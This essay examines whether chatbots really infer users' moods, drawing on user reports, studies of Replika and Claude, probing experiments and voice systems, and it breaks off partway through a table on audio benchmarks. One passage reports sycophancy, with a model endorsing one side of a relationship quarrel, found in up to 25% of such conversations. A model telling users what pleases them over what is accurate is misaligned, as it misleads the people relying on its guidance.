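# When a chatbot seems to read your mood and jokes to match

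## What do users report, and what would make the report true?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people prefer. People mostly use chatbots for work, but some users say a chatbot sensed how they felt and answered with a joke that suited the moment.

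People felt understood by computer programs long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords from what a person typed and using fixed rules to turn them into a reply. Rocha (2025) recounts in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* that people quickly grew attached to ELIZA and confided in it. Even Weizenbaum's secretary, who understood the program better than most, became emotionally invested.

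ELIZA illustrates the difference between mood inference and attunement, which users tend to confuse. Mood inference means estimating how a user feels from what the user writes, says or shows. Attunement means a reply's apparent fit to the user's mood, whatever produced the fit. ELIZA's users experienced attunement even though the program had no estimate of anyone's mood. Modern chatbots can do far more with a sentence than ELIZA could, so mood inference is at least possible for them, but the user's experience might be much the same whether or not it occurs.

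### Accounts from voice and text

In March 2024 the technology journalist Ryan Morrison talked to EVI, a voice assistant from the startup Hume that responds to the user's tone of voice as well as the words. He described the conversation in Tom's Guide's *I just had a conversation with an empathic AI chatbot*. He asked EVI whether it could tell from their conversation if he had eaten breakfast. EVI answered that his tone was "peckish and determined", so he had probably skipped it. Morrison counted this as entirely correct, since his breakfast had been strong coffee. EVI then offered to be his "virtual breakfast buddy" and joked that it would skip the actual coffee to avoid a short circuit. Morrison was amazed and in "complete fear" at the correct guess, but he noted that the accuracy of the system's emotional analysis was unclear.

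Text chat leaves a better record, because both sides of the exchange stay on the screen. Rocha studied posts and screenshots that users had shared unprompted on the 79,000-member Reddit forum for Replika, a companion chatbot (one sold mainly for friendship, romance or company). One screenshot from 2022 shows a user typing in a loose, playful style and the Replika replying in the same style, in a conversation that turns to the idea of getting high together. Rocha's examples of this copying include stretched words ("yesssss"), casual lower case ("omg i cant handle this") and capitals for emphasis ("oh HELL YES"). In the post's title, the user says they had made the companion a year earlier and abandoned it, had now been talking to it for about an hour, and already loved it.

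A second screenshot in the study shows a different user talking about heartbreak. Here the Replika uses no stretched letters, and its style is more formal, like the user's. Then the user writes "I hate your creators very much", and the app produces a reply that reads like a company statement. The user posted the exchange as "Propaganda from Luka", referring to the company that makes Replika. Rocha finds that users across the forum attribute the fitting replies to their companion and blame the company for the jarring ones, although the same app produces both.

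Replying in the user's emotional tone is called mirroring, and it may make a chatbot feel attentive. Users in Rocha's study see slang, typos, humour and playfulness as signs that the companion is "real". In *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Reissman reports Rocha's observation that the bots tend to adopt a user's sentence structure as well as their typing style. But a program can copy "yesssss" without estimating anything about the person who typed it. A screenshot of a playful exchange is therefore good evidence that the chatbot mirrored the user's style, but much weaker evidence that it inferred their mood.

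Other users make a broader claim about how the chatbot treats them in general, rather than in any single reply. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30 of them. One interviewee, a 23-year-old man in Germany, felt isolated after moving to a new city and began to confide in ChatGPT as he might in a counsellor. "It knows how to talk to me, ask questions, and adapt itself to me", he said. The survey suggests that other users share his impression. On a seven-point scale, they gave ChatGPT an average of 4.32 and Replika 5.05 for theory of mind, the capacity to grasp what other people believe. These ratings record heavy users' opinions of their chatbots and don't establish whether the chatbots have that capacity.

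Users sometimes take back their first impression. A writer for Michigan Public (2025) went on an experimental "date" with a chatbot named Javier that told bad dad jokes for much of the evening. When she spoke of missing her husband, the replies stayed on the subject, and she felt that he "listened". She wrote that for a moment "it felt like something", but then she decided that it wasn't. In the same article, a woman named Cohen tried a chatbot boyfriend called Ross, which confessed to cheating on her within the first 10 or 11 messages. That relationship lasted three days. I suspect that forums contain more screenshots of chats like the one with Javier than like the one with Ross, since people share what moved them, though they also share spectacular failures.

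### The case of Emma

The most talked-about example of late 2026 is Emma, a video persona that listens, talks and changes expression in real time. The Seattle startup Nuance Labs launched it on 9 November. Two former Apple employees with doctorates founded the company, which had raised $10 million by the time Upstarts Media published *This Seattle Startup Is Building The First Emotional AI*. Emma's likeness comes from Courtney Goffney, a Californian actress and dancer who won the role through an audition, according to Skinner's *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, cites the company's own count of more than a million conversations with Emma and a second persona, Nora, in two weeks.

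Nuance Labs' launch page, *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), describes Emma as "curious and quick-witted", with opinions and a readiness to disagree. The company calls other AI agreeable to a fault and blames this on the data developers use to train models to give answers people rate highly. These are claims about a designed character, and the page offers no test of whether Emma's wit suits the user's mood.

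Nuance Labs did test timing. It took 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations and compared when each system began its reply with when the original person had answered. Emma's underlying model overlapped with the human timing 89% of the time, and the next closest system did so 35% of the time. The company designed the test, supplied the recordings and ran the comparison itself. It also reached two of the rival systems, GPT-Live and Gemini Live, over the internet, so their timings include network delay. Even at face value, the result only shows when a reply starts, not whether a joke in it is well judged.

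Nuance Labs says the first people to talk to Emma found it amazing and "a little unsettling", often at the same time. Some of the public reaction was similarly mixed. When the streamer Kai Cenat tried Emma with his camera on, it correctly named the colour of his hoodie and described what he was doing, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter*. It also guessed that his favourite artist was Michael Jackson, and Cenat jokingly called it a "demon". The Free Press Journal's *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter* reports that he kept asking whether it had hacked into his database, and adds that Jackson's popularity makes the guess less surprising.

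Naming the colour of a hoodie requires only a camera and a model that can describe an image, and the answer would be the same whether Cenat was elated or miserable. The Michael Jackson guess concerns his taste, not his mood. Both can startle users into feeling that the machine knows something about them, and they could easily mistake that for having their mood read. Nuance Labs acknowledges, as IBTimes UK notes, that Emma can miss conversational cues and misinterpret what the camera shows.

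Emma's best-known joke has no mood in it either. A user who wanted to find out whether she was talking to a human asked Emma to repeat the letter "A" 100 times. Hindustan Times' *AI avatar Emma malfunctions in spooky video* describes the first response: a joke about the number of repetitions and a question about what Emma would get in return. That is a decent comic answer to a tedious request, and it would suit a cheerful user and a gloomy one equally well. (Emma then complied, and after 30 to 40 repetitions the voice broke down into shrieks.)

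### Four steps from a mood to a fitting reply

For a report of mood-reading to be true, a chain of events has to hold from one end to the other:

1. The user gave off a cue, in words, voice or face.
2. The model registered the cue.
3. The reply changed because of it.
4. The user noticed that fit, and felt read on account of it.

Morrison's breakfast exchange is a good case to check against each link in the chain, because he reports it in some detail and it impressed him so much. He could have felt exactly as he did with any of the links missing.

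Morrison's voice may have given no sign of an empty stomach. He had asked a yes-or-no question, and a random guess would be right half the time. The scoring was also generous. Strong coffee counted as a skipped breakfast, but it might also have counted as having had something if EVI had guessed that instead. Morrison confirmed the guess about breakfast but didn't say whether he felt "determined", the part of EVI's answer closest to a mood.

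Even if hunger did put an edge in his voice, the model could have missed it and still used the word "peckish", because Morrison had just brought up breakfast and the word fits the topic. EVI gave a reason for its guess that sounded like an observation, but a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the answer. Finding out whether a model registered a cue requires other evidence, such as its internal activity or its response to the same words in a different voice.

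Even if the model had correctly registered a hungry, determined man, it might have made the same joke about coffee and circuits to anyone who mentioned breakfast. The joke suits a drowsy person at least as well as a determined one. To test whether mood mattered, one could keep the words the same, vary the mood in the voice, and see whether the joke changes. Morrison had one conversation and was writing a product review, so he had no reason to do this, but without some such comparison the "because" in the third step is a guess.

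A user's report that a chatbot read his mood can also be right by accident. Hume claims that EVI adjusts its tone of voice to the user's expressions. Suppose it did this well with Morrison, but he didn't notice because the breakfast guess had taken over the conversation. The system would have responded to his mood, and he would have felt read, but its response wouldn't be why he felt that way.

Morrison's account can't settle whether EVI read his mood. A first-hand report is good evidence that a user felt the chatbot had read their mood, and it may preserve the cue and the reply, but the user can't see what happened in between. The Replika screenshots are somewhat better evidence because they show both the playful typing and the playful answer. The contrast between the playful exchange and the heartbroken one also fits the idea that the replies depend on what the user shows. But the exchanges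 came from two users in separate conversations, each of whom chose what to post, and the visible difference was in style.

Conversely, a model might correctly infer that a user is sad and then produce a joke the user doesn't find funny, which would be mood inference without attunement. Users are unlikely to report this as mood-reading, so first-hand accounts will tend to omit it.

### Feeling read and feeling agreed with

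A reply can please a user for reasons that have little to do with mood. Suppose someone types, "flight cancelled AGAIN, third time this month, love that for me". If the model estimates that the writer is fed up behind the joke, it has performed mood inference. Replying in the same dry tone is mirroring. Telling the writer that anyone would be furious is validation, which means telling users that their feelings, views or conduct are justified. Telling the writer that the airline owes them a large refund just to please them, without regard to the rules, is sycophancy, which means favouring what pleases or agrees with the user over what is accurate or useful.

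Any of these replies might leave the traveller feeling understood. Validation is often reasonable, since three cancelled flights in a month would annoy most people. Sycophancy is a fault by definition, but the user may find it hard to tell from being understood. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of a model that agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. Using an automatic classifier, the company found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. A user who has just had their side of a quarrel confirmed could easily report that the chatbot understood them.

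### How common are emotional conversations?

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), also from Anthropic, is the largest study here. It looked for "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges that people enter out of an emotional or psychological need. These include counselling, coaching, companionship, advice about other people and romantic roleplay. The random sample contained 4,459,238 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, according to the appendix. Software filtered out tasks such as writing stories and classified 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample, as affective. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

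A newer figure is higher, but it measures a different category, so it doesn't show a doubling in a year. In its 2026 study, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April, filtered them for unique users to get about 639,000, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. That category covers people who ask what they should do in their own lives. It includes calm questions about whether to take a job, as well as questions about money and health, but may leave out people who only want to vent.

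Both figures are for Claude, which Anthropic did not design for companionship, and rates on an app such as Replika may be very different. The 2025 study also covers only text conversations, and Anthropic cites an OpenAI finding that emotional topics come up more often in voice conversations.

Neither study measures how often users feel read, because the classifiers sort conversations by topic. A programmer whose code has failed for the fifth time might feel read when the chatbot makes a joke that suits their mood, but the classifier would label the conversation as work. Someone else might feel misunderstood throughout an hour-long conversation labelled as counselling. The 2025 study did find that users' language became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages of a supportive conversation, but Anthropic cautions that this measures expressed language, not emotional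 states. People may open with the problem and discuss it more neutrally later. To count how often users feel read, researchers would have to ask them, preferably soon after the relevant reply.

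## How can a chatbot tell a mood from typed words?

Suppose someone types to a chatbot, "Third rejection today lol. Anyway, can you fix this regex?" A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern that programmers use to search text. The writer doesn't name a feeling, but most people would suspect that the day was going badly. A language model can make a similar guess, even though nobody gave it rules about moods.

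### Why predicting text involves mood

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process doesn't require anyone to label the passages as sad or cheerful.

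Mood changes what people write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues give the example of a frustrated customer, who will phrase things differently from a satisfied one. They argue that a model predicting such text is likely to do better if it represents the writer's emotional state.

Some invented numbers show the gain. Say half of the people who post about a rejection are hurt and half are amused. Of the hurt ones, 30% go on to write about giving up, against 2% of the amused ones. A model that can't tell the two groups apart can do no better than predict 16% for everyone. A model that can tell them apart can predict 30% for one group and 2% for the other, which is closer to what each group does. In general:

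P(next words | text) = sum over moods of [P(next words | mood, text) × P(mood | text)]

Anything inside the model that makes the last term more precise tends to improve its predictions, so training favours it. Developers later train the model to reply as an assistant, and Sofroniew and colleagues think it draws on what it learned about people in the first stage when it does so.

### The cues in one short message

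"Rejection" is the clearest cue in the example, but it doesn't show what happened. The writer may have lost a job or had an article turned down. Since the next sentence is about code, a colleague may have refused a proposed change to a program, which is annoying but rarely very upsetting. In any of these cases, "third" and "today" suggest a worse mood.

"Lol" after a joke usually means that something was funny, but after bad news it often softens the news or signals that the reader needn't make a fuss. "Anyway" closes the subject before anyone can respond to it. The full stop after "lol" looks flat, while "THIRD rejection today lol!!!" would suggest someone more energetic, either amused or furious.

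The writer also uses only four words for the bad news. Length is a weak cue, but it may help. Zhang and Zhong (2025) assembled a large collection of Reddit-style messages for *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*. The sad messages had a median length of 27 words, and the surprised ones 12. A model sorted the messages by emotion and wrote or rewrote many of them, so the figures are only a rough guide to how sad people write.

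Cues like "lol" are harder to use than an outright statement of feeling. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, then had other people and several language models guess the labels. The guesses matched best when a post contained explicit words like "happy" or "thank you", or asked a direct question that showed confusion. They matched badly when the words were plain. One user introduced a pet with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Many other users chose "neutral" for posts that seemed to carry emotion, and the person with the regex might also choose "neutral".

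A change from a user's earlier messages can reveal more about their mood than anything in the new message itself. Four clipped words may be a sign of a changed mood if the user usually sends cheerful paragraphs, but they mean little if the user always writes that way. The model can use earlier messages from the same conversation, and some chatbots also store notes from past conversations and insert them into the text that the model works from. A note might record a fact, such as that the user has been looking for work since March, or a habit, such as putting "lol" in every message. For a user with that habit, another "lol" is almost no evidence of their current mood.

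### How an earlier message shifts the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how these cues ought to combine:

P(mood | words) ∝ P(words | mood) × P(mood)

P(mood) is how likely each mood was before the message arrived. P(words | mood) is how often a person in that mood would write such a message. To get the probability of each mood given the words, we multiply the two for each mood and scale the results to add up to 100%. The example below uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, only three moods.

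| Mood | Probability before | Such messages per 1,000 in this mood | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amused | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Hurt | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | 21% |
| Resigned | 30% | 6 | 1.8 | 62% |

Amusement was the most likely mood at first, but resignation is now more likely because resigned people are the most likely to mention a third rejection and change the subject. On these numbers, someone who assumed the writer was resigned would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

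Now suppose that an hour earlier the same user had written, "Really thought I'd got this one. I'd already told my mum." Say that hurt people are eight times as likely as amused people to write this, and resigned people twice as likely. This message alone moves the probabilities to 19% amused, 59% hurt and 22% resigned. The regex message then moves them to 6%, 54% and 40%, so the most likely mood is now hurt rather than resigned.

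A different earlier message could make amusement the most likely mood, even though the regex message is word for word the same in all three cases. If the user had written, "Bet my flatmate I can collect five rejections by Friday", and amused people were 20 times as likely as hurt people to write that (and resigned people twice as likely as hurt people), the probability that the user is amused would be 70%.

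The calculation assumes that the user's mood stayed the same between the messages and that the messages are related only through that mood. Real conversations break both assumptions. A language model also doesn't contain this table. The formula describes a good way to estimate mood from the evidence, and a model's estimate may or may not come close to the result.

It is less clear how much a user's history helps in practice. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to estimate people's moods from short texts. US service-industry workers wrote the texts over several years in answer to "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how energised they were). The team gave a language model 15 rated examples and asked it to estimate the ratings for new texts. With examples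 from the same writer, its estimates of valence correlated with the writer's ratings at 0.647, where 1 would be a perfect match. With examples from other people, the correlation was 0.629 or 0.657, depending on the set-up. Giving the model 20 of the writer's own examples instead of 10 raised the correlation from 0.617 to 0.661, but didn't improve its estimates of arousal.

So knowing the writer added little in that test, and a chatbot's memory might add less, because ordinary users don't attach mood ratings to their messages. The team also tried to forecast how a writer's mood would change by the next entry. Their best system ignored the text and used only recent ratings and what it had learned about each user. It probably succeeded partly because a very low rating tends to be followed by a higher one. Still, a stored note that a user felt awful yesterday may help a chatbot more than a stored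 sample of the user's writing.

### Signs of emotion inside the model

Bayes' rule explains why an estimate of mood would be useful, but it doesn't show whether models form one. To find out, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity without changing the model. If the probe can distinguish sad messages from angry ones using only that activity, the activity must carry information that separates them.

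Zhang and Zhong probed seven models from the Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 families. They began with 300,000 English Reddit comments and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, sort them into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Many were labeled neutral, so the same model rewrote some of those to express an emotion and wrote about 60,000 new posts. About 400,000 messages remained after filtering. The researchers trained their probes on 90% of them and tested the probes on a balanced sample from the rest, where random guessing would score about 14%.

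They compared each probe's accuracy with the model's own accuracy when asked to name the emotion. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe was right 72% of the time and the model 51%. For Qwen3-8B the scores were 81% and 79%, and for LLaMA 3.1-8B both were about 77%. The smaller models apparently held information about emotion that didn't show in their answers, though the probe also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, while the models were given none.

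A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the previous one. Emotion became detectable in the early layers and was clearest before the final one. In Qwen3-4B, probe accuracy rose from chance at the input to 64% a quarter of the way through, peaked at 80% three-quarters of the way through, and fell to 79% at the final layer. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, it peaked at 78% halfway through. Zhang and Zhong suggest that the last layers help choose the next word, which may blur the emotional signal.

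The signal also lasted into the model's reply. The researchers had two of the models write replies of up to 512 tokens, and trained a probe to recover the emotion of the user's message from the model's activity at different points in the reply. Traces lasted for hundreds of tokens, with anger and fear lasting longest and joy and surprise fading faster. A model could spend a long paragraph repairing the regex and still have some trace of "third rejection today" in its activity when it wrote a closing remark. But the probe may partly have detected the reply's own tone, since a sympathetic opening also suggests that the user was upset.

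These accuracy figures measure agreement with Qwen3-32B, not with the people who wrote the comments. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge that using the same family of models to create and judge the data may bias the results. Their paper unintentionally illustrates the problem with a sample "sadness" message that reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

More generally, a probe that detects sadness doesn't prove that the model itself represents the user as sad. The word "rejection" must leave some trace in the model's activity for the model to process the sentence. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn to connect that trace with sadness, even if the model never does. And if the model does represent the user as sad, that representation might not affect the reply. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output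 changes too.

### Does Claude separate the user's emotion from its own?

Sofroniew and colleagues made that kind of change in a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each story about a character who felt that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each emotion, such as "sad" or "proud", which they call an emotion vector.

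The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotion words. A user's message about a dog that died that morning activated "sad", and one about a son graduating top of his class activated "proud", although neither message named the feeling. Earlier context also affected how the model processed later text. In one test, a user wrote that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described the same anniversary party in the same words. The two versions still differed in the model's later layers throughout the identical part, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. The regex message similarly puts a neutral request after news that might affect how the model reads it.

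In all of these examples the user's feeling and a suitable reply go together, so the vectors might reflect either one. To separate them, the researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user had put their entire retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's recommendation. The researchers measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the marker that opens the model's reply. The two sets barely correlated (0.11). The "loving" vector rose at the start of the reply in every case, whatever the user had expressed. Readings at the start of the reply also predicted the emotional tone of the text that followed (0.87) much better than readings from the user's message (0.59).

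Claude represents the user's emotion separately from the emotion on Claude's side of the conversation, but it has no representation reserved for the user. Sofroniew and colleagues built probes from dialogues in which each speaker had a different emotion. They found one representation for the emotion of whoever is speaking at that point and another, pointing in a nearly unrelated direction, for the emotion of the other speaker. They found the same pair when they replaced the human and the AI with two generic characters. While Claude writes a reply, the user is the other speaker, so the second representation is the one for the user's emotion. The researchers stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything.

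Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal closer to a mood in the everyday sense, one that records a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation even when it has no bearing on the current sentence. They didn't find a convincing one. A probe trained for the purpose did well on its own test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. They think the model instead looks back to earlier parts of the text when the emotion becomes relevant. If they're right, Claude would recover the user's hurt from "third rejection today" only when it mattered to the next words, rather than keeping track of it while fixing the regex.

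A vector's activity isn't always a good estimate of the user's mood, because it can track the danger of the situation instead. In another test message, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's message, even though the user still said they felt great.

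The evidence that Claude uses these representations comes from steering, which means adding an emotion vector to the model's internal activity as it runs. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. A probe alone couldn't have shown this effect. But the experiment changed how Claude ranked activities, not its estimate of a user's mood, so it doesn't show whether such an estimate would shape a particular joke.

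### Systems with a separate mood classifier

Some developers use a separate program, rather than the language model, to score the mood of each message and choose instructions for the model's reply. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT-support chatbot built this way. VADER, a program that uses fixed rules to rate how positive or negative a text is, scored every user message. The score determined which of three instructions ChatGPT-3.5 received, each naming an emotion and a suitable tone. A second version always had instructions to stay stoic and focus on the problem.

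With this design, the mood estimate is a number that the developers can inspect without searching the model's internal activity, and it affects the reply because they built the system that way. The estimate may still be poor. A rule-based scorer that counts "rejection" as negative and "lol" as positive could cancel one against the other and treat the regex message as neutral. Brun and colleagues note that VADER may miss nuance. Their system also scored each message on its own, so an earlier line about telling one's mum would not have changed a later message's score.

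The study was a pilot for a class project, and its 30 participants were mostly friends and family of the researchers. Each participant received an invented IT problem, such as Word crashing on opening, and an invented state of mind, such as having had a rough day at work. Fourteen then used the emotion-sensitive chatbot and 16 used the stoic one. Before and after using the chatbot, they rated 20 positive and negative feelings on PANAS, a standard questionnaire.

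Participants who used the emotion-sensitive chatbot were not significantly more likely to say their problem was resolved; two-thirds of all participants said it was. Negative feelings fell from 2.49 to 1.90 on a five-point scale, again with no significant difference between the groups. But participants trusted the emotion-sensitive version more (4.14 against 3.13 out of 5) and were more confident that it had the necessary knowledge (4.36 against 3.44). They also rated it as more supportive and understanding (4.21 against 3.31), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

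This suggests that a chatbot that responds to emotion can seem more competent without being so. It doesn't show that reading the mood correctly made the difference, because the other chatbot was instructed to respond flatly, and participants may have preferred a warmer one. A better control would be a third chatbot that was just as expressive but matched its tone to somebody else's messages. If people rated that one equally highly, accuracy would have had little effect on the ratings.

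### How accurate is mood inference from text?

How well chatbots score depends heavily on what researchers count as correct, and the most impressive scores come from tests with an answer key. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies of those tests.

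In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is based on psychological theory about which situations produce which emotions. Doing well on such questions takes real knowledge about emotions. But Alfonso is fictional and the item states everything relevant about him, so there are no actual feelings that could contradict the answer. Three of the five tests ask how best to manage an emotion, rather than what someone feels.

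Scores are lower when the material is natural speech or writing and outside readers decide which emotion it expresses. *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) tested five models on transcripts of short clips from YouTube monologues, such as book and film reviews, which human experts had sorted into seven emotions. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.49 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, counts both missed emotions and false alarms, and gives each emotion equal weight. Many of the errors were near misses, such as taking contentment for joy, and the model scored 0.70 on a different measure that penalised those less. Outside readers are also an unreliable standard. In the same study, five people labelled texts that the models had written to express an emotion, and they agreed only moderately with one another.

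A user who says a chatbot read their mood is making a claim about how they felt. The most directly relevant studies therefore compare a model's estimate with the writer's own report of their mood.

Li and colleagues did this with 729 posts from 123 people. Each writer labelled their own posts with one or more of 27 emotions or "neutral". Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored a macro F1 of 0.32 out of a possible 1, and strangers who differed on at least two of those traits scored 0.28. A majority vote of five language models scored 0.40, which was better than the human readers but still often wrong. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race barely helped. The writers labelled what their posts expressed, sometimes months after writing them, which isn't quite the same as reporting how they felt at the time.

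In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings. They then hid the emotion words, 251 different ones in all, and had models fill them in. GPT-4o supplied the writer's exact word 31% of the time, and 36% when it first saw four similar examples. Exact matching is harsh because it counts "thankful" and "grateful" as different answers. But when the researchers broke each word down into eight basic emotions and a positive or negative leaning, GPT-4o's full profile still matched the writer's only 39% of the time, or 44% with examples. Giving it the whole of a long post, which added about 1,000 words of context on average, made no difference.

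In the most recent and most favourable of these comparisons, Hryhoryeva and colleagues used GPT-5 to estimate how the service workers felt. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.667 with the workers' own ratings of how pleasant they felt, and 0.554 with their ratings of how energised they felt. The first figure means that the estimates account for a little under half of the variation in the pleasantness ratings. Newer models may do better. But these workers were answering a direct question about how they felt, unlike the person with the regex.

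These figures use different scales, so they can't show which study had the better results. Together they suggest that a current model reading ordinary text can often tell whether a mood is pleasant or unpleasant, but is much less reliable at telling whether someone is hurt or merely resigned.

A wrong reading can also be hard to spot. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts where GPT-4o's word conveyed different emotions from the writer's, and asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without telling them whose word was whose. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89.

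## Can a chatbot hear or see how someone feels?

The person with the regex might have said aloud, "Third rejection today. Anyway, can you fix this regex?" Quick, bright speech would suggest that they were taking the rejection well, while slow, flat speech would suggest that they weren't. These cues are part of prosody, which is the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of speech. A chatbot can respond to prosody only if that information reaches the model that writes the reply, which depends on how the developers built the system.

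### From transcripts to continuous listening

The oldest design uses three models in sequence. The first turns the user's speech into text, the second, a language model, writes a reply, and the third reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) notes that information could get lost between the models. The bright and flat versions of the regex request produce the same transcript, so the language model has to treat them alike. It can still guess from the words that a third rejection hurts, but it would make the same guess whatever the speaker's tone of voice.

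In *TASTE2*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a way to keep the separate parts without losing how the voice sounds. Their system pairs each piece of text with numbers that record how it sounded. They tested whether the system could speak in a requested style, such as faster or with a certain emotion, but not whether it adapts to a mood the user never mentions.

Other systems skip the transcript. An encoder converts the sound into numbers, and a connecting component puts them into a form the language model can process. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode took in and produced audio within a single model, so prosody could reach the part that composed the reply. But it worked in turns and relied on silence to detect when the user had finished, so it could easily interrupt someone who had paused to steady their voice.

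A full-duplex system takes in sound while it speaks. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares this to a telephone call, and older turn-taking systems to a walkie-talkie. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026 as the model behind ChatGPT Voice, is full-duplex. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, or stay quiet while they think.

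A well-timed "mhmm" could be enough to make a chatbot seem sympathetic. If it comes just after someone says "third rejection today", it may feel like a response to their disappointment, although the model might have produced it after any statement of that length.

### What OpenAI claims for GPT-Live

OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. It reports that they "strongly preferred" GPT-Live overall and for turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. The announcement's text gives no percentages. None of these measures tests whether the model understood how the speaker felt, and a chatbot could do well on all of them by being quick and polite.

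The announcement doesn't claim that GPT-Live can tell a user's mood from their voice. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) comes closest, stating that the models can follow pauses, interruptions and changes in pace. Pace is part of prosody, but the card presents it as a guide to when the model should reply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, written for developers, mentions tone, but it means the tone of the chatbot's own voice, which developers can set in its standing instructions.

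Press reports have made larger claims, but about different things. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* argues that a system that sounds and responds more like a person will probably increase the risk of emotional dependency, which is a prediction about users. The claim about emotional cues goes back to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in 2024. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users 'emotionally attached'* reported that the model's voice mode could "mirror or counter emotional cues" in a user's voice, and mentioned demo videos in which the model sounded close to tears. A tearful voice shows that a model can express emotion, but not that it can detect emotion in someone else.

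Prosody could also get lost when GPT-Live passes a harder question to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. GPT-Live keeps talking while the other model works. In the version for developers, OpenAI describes this second model as a text model. If GPT-Live sends it only text, the second model will have no sign that the speaker's voice was flat unless GPT-Live describes the voice in words.

### Do audio models use the voice or only the words?

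Ordinary speech makes it hard to test whether a chatbot hears emotion in a voice, because someone who sounds angry is often saying angry things. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used a benchmark called LISTEN to separate the effects of words and voice. In some clips, actors say neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotional voices. In others, the words and voice express the same emotion. In a set of sarcastic lines from television shows, the two conflict, and a final set contains only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

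The models had to choose the speaker's emotion from a list. For clips with words, the researchers tested them on the transcript alone, the audio alone, and both together. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the five models that accepted audio. Its scores are below, along with the score for always choosing the most common emotion in the audio.

| Type of clip | Transcript only | Audio only | Both | Most common emotion |
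|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Matching words and voice | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting words and voice | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| No words | – | 15.7% | – | 32.6% |

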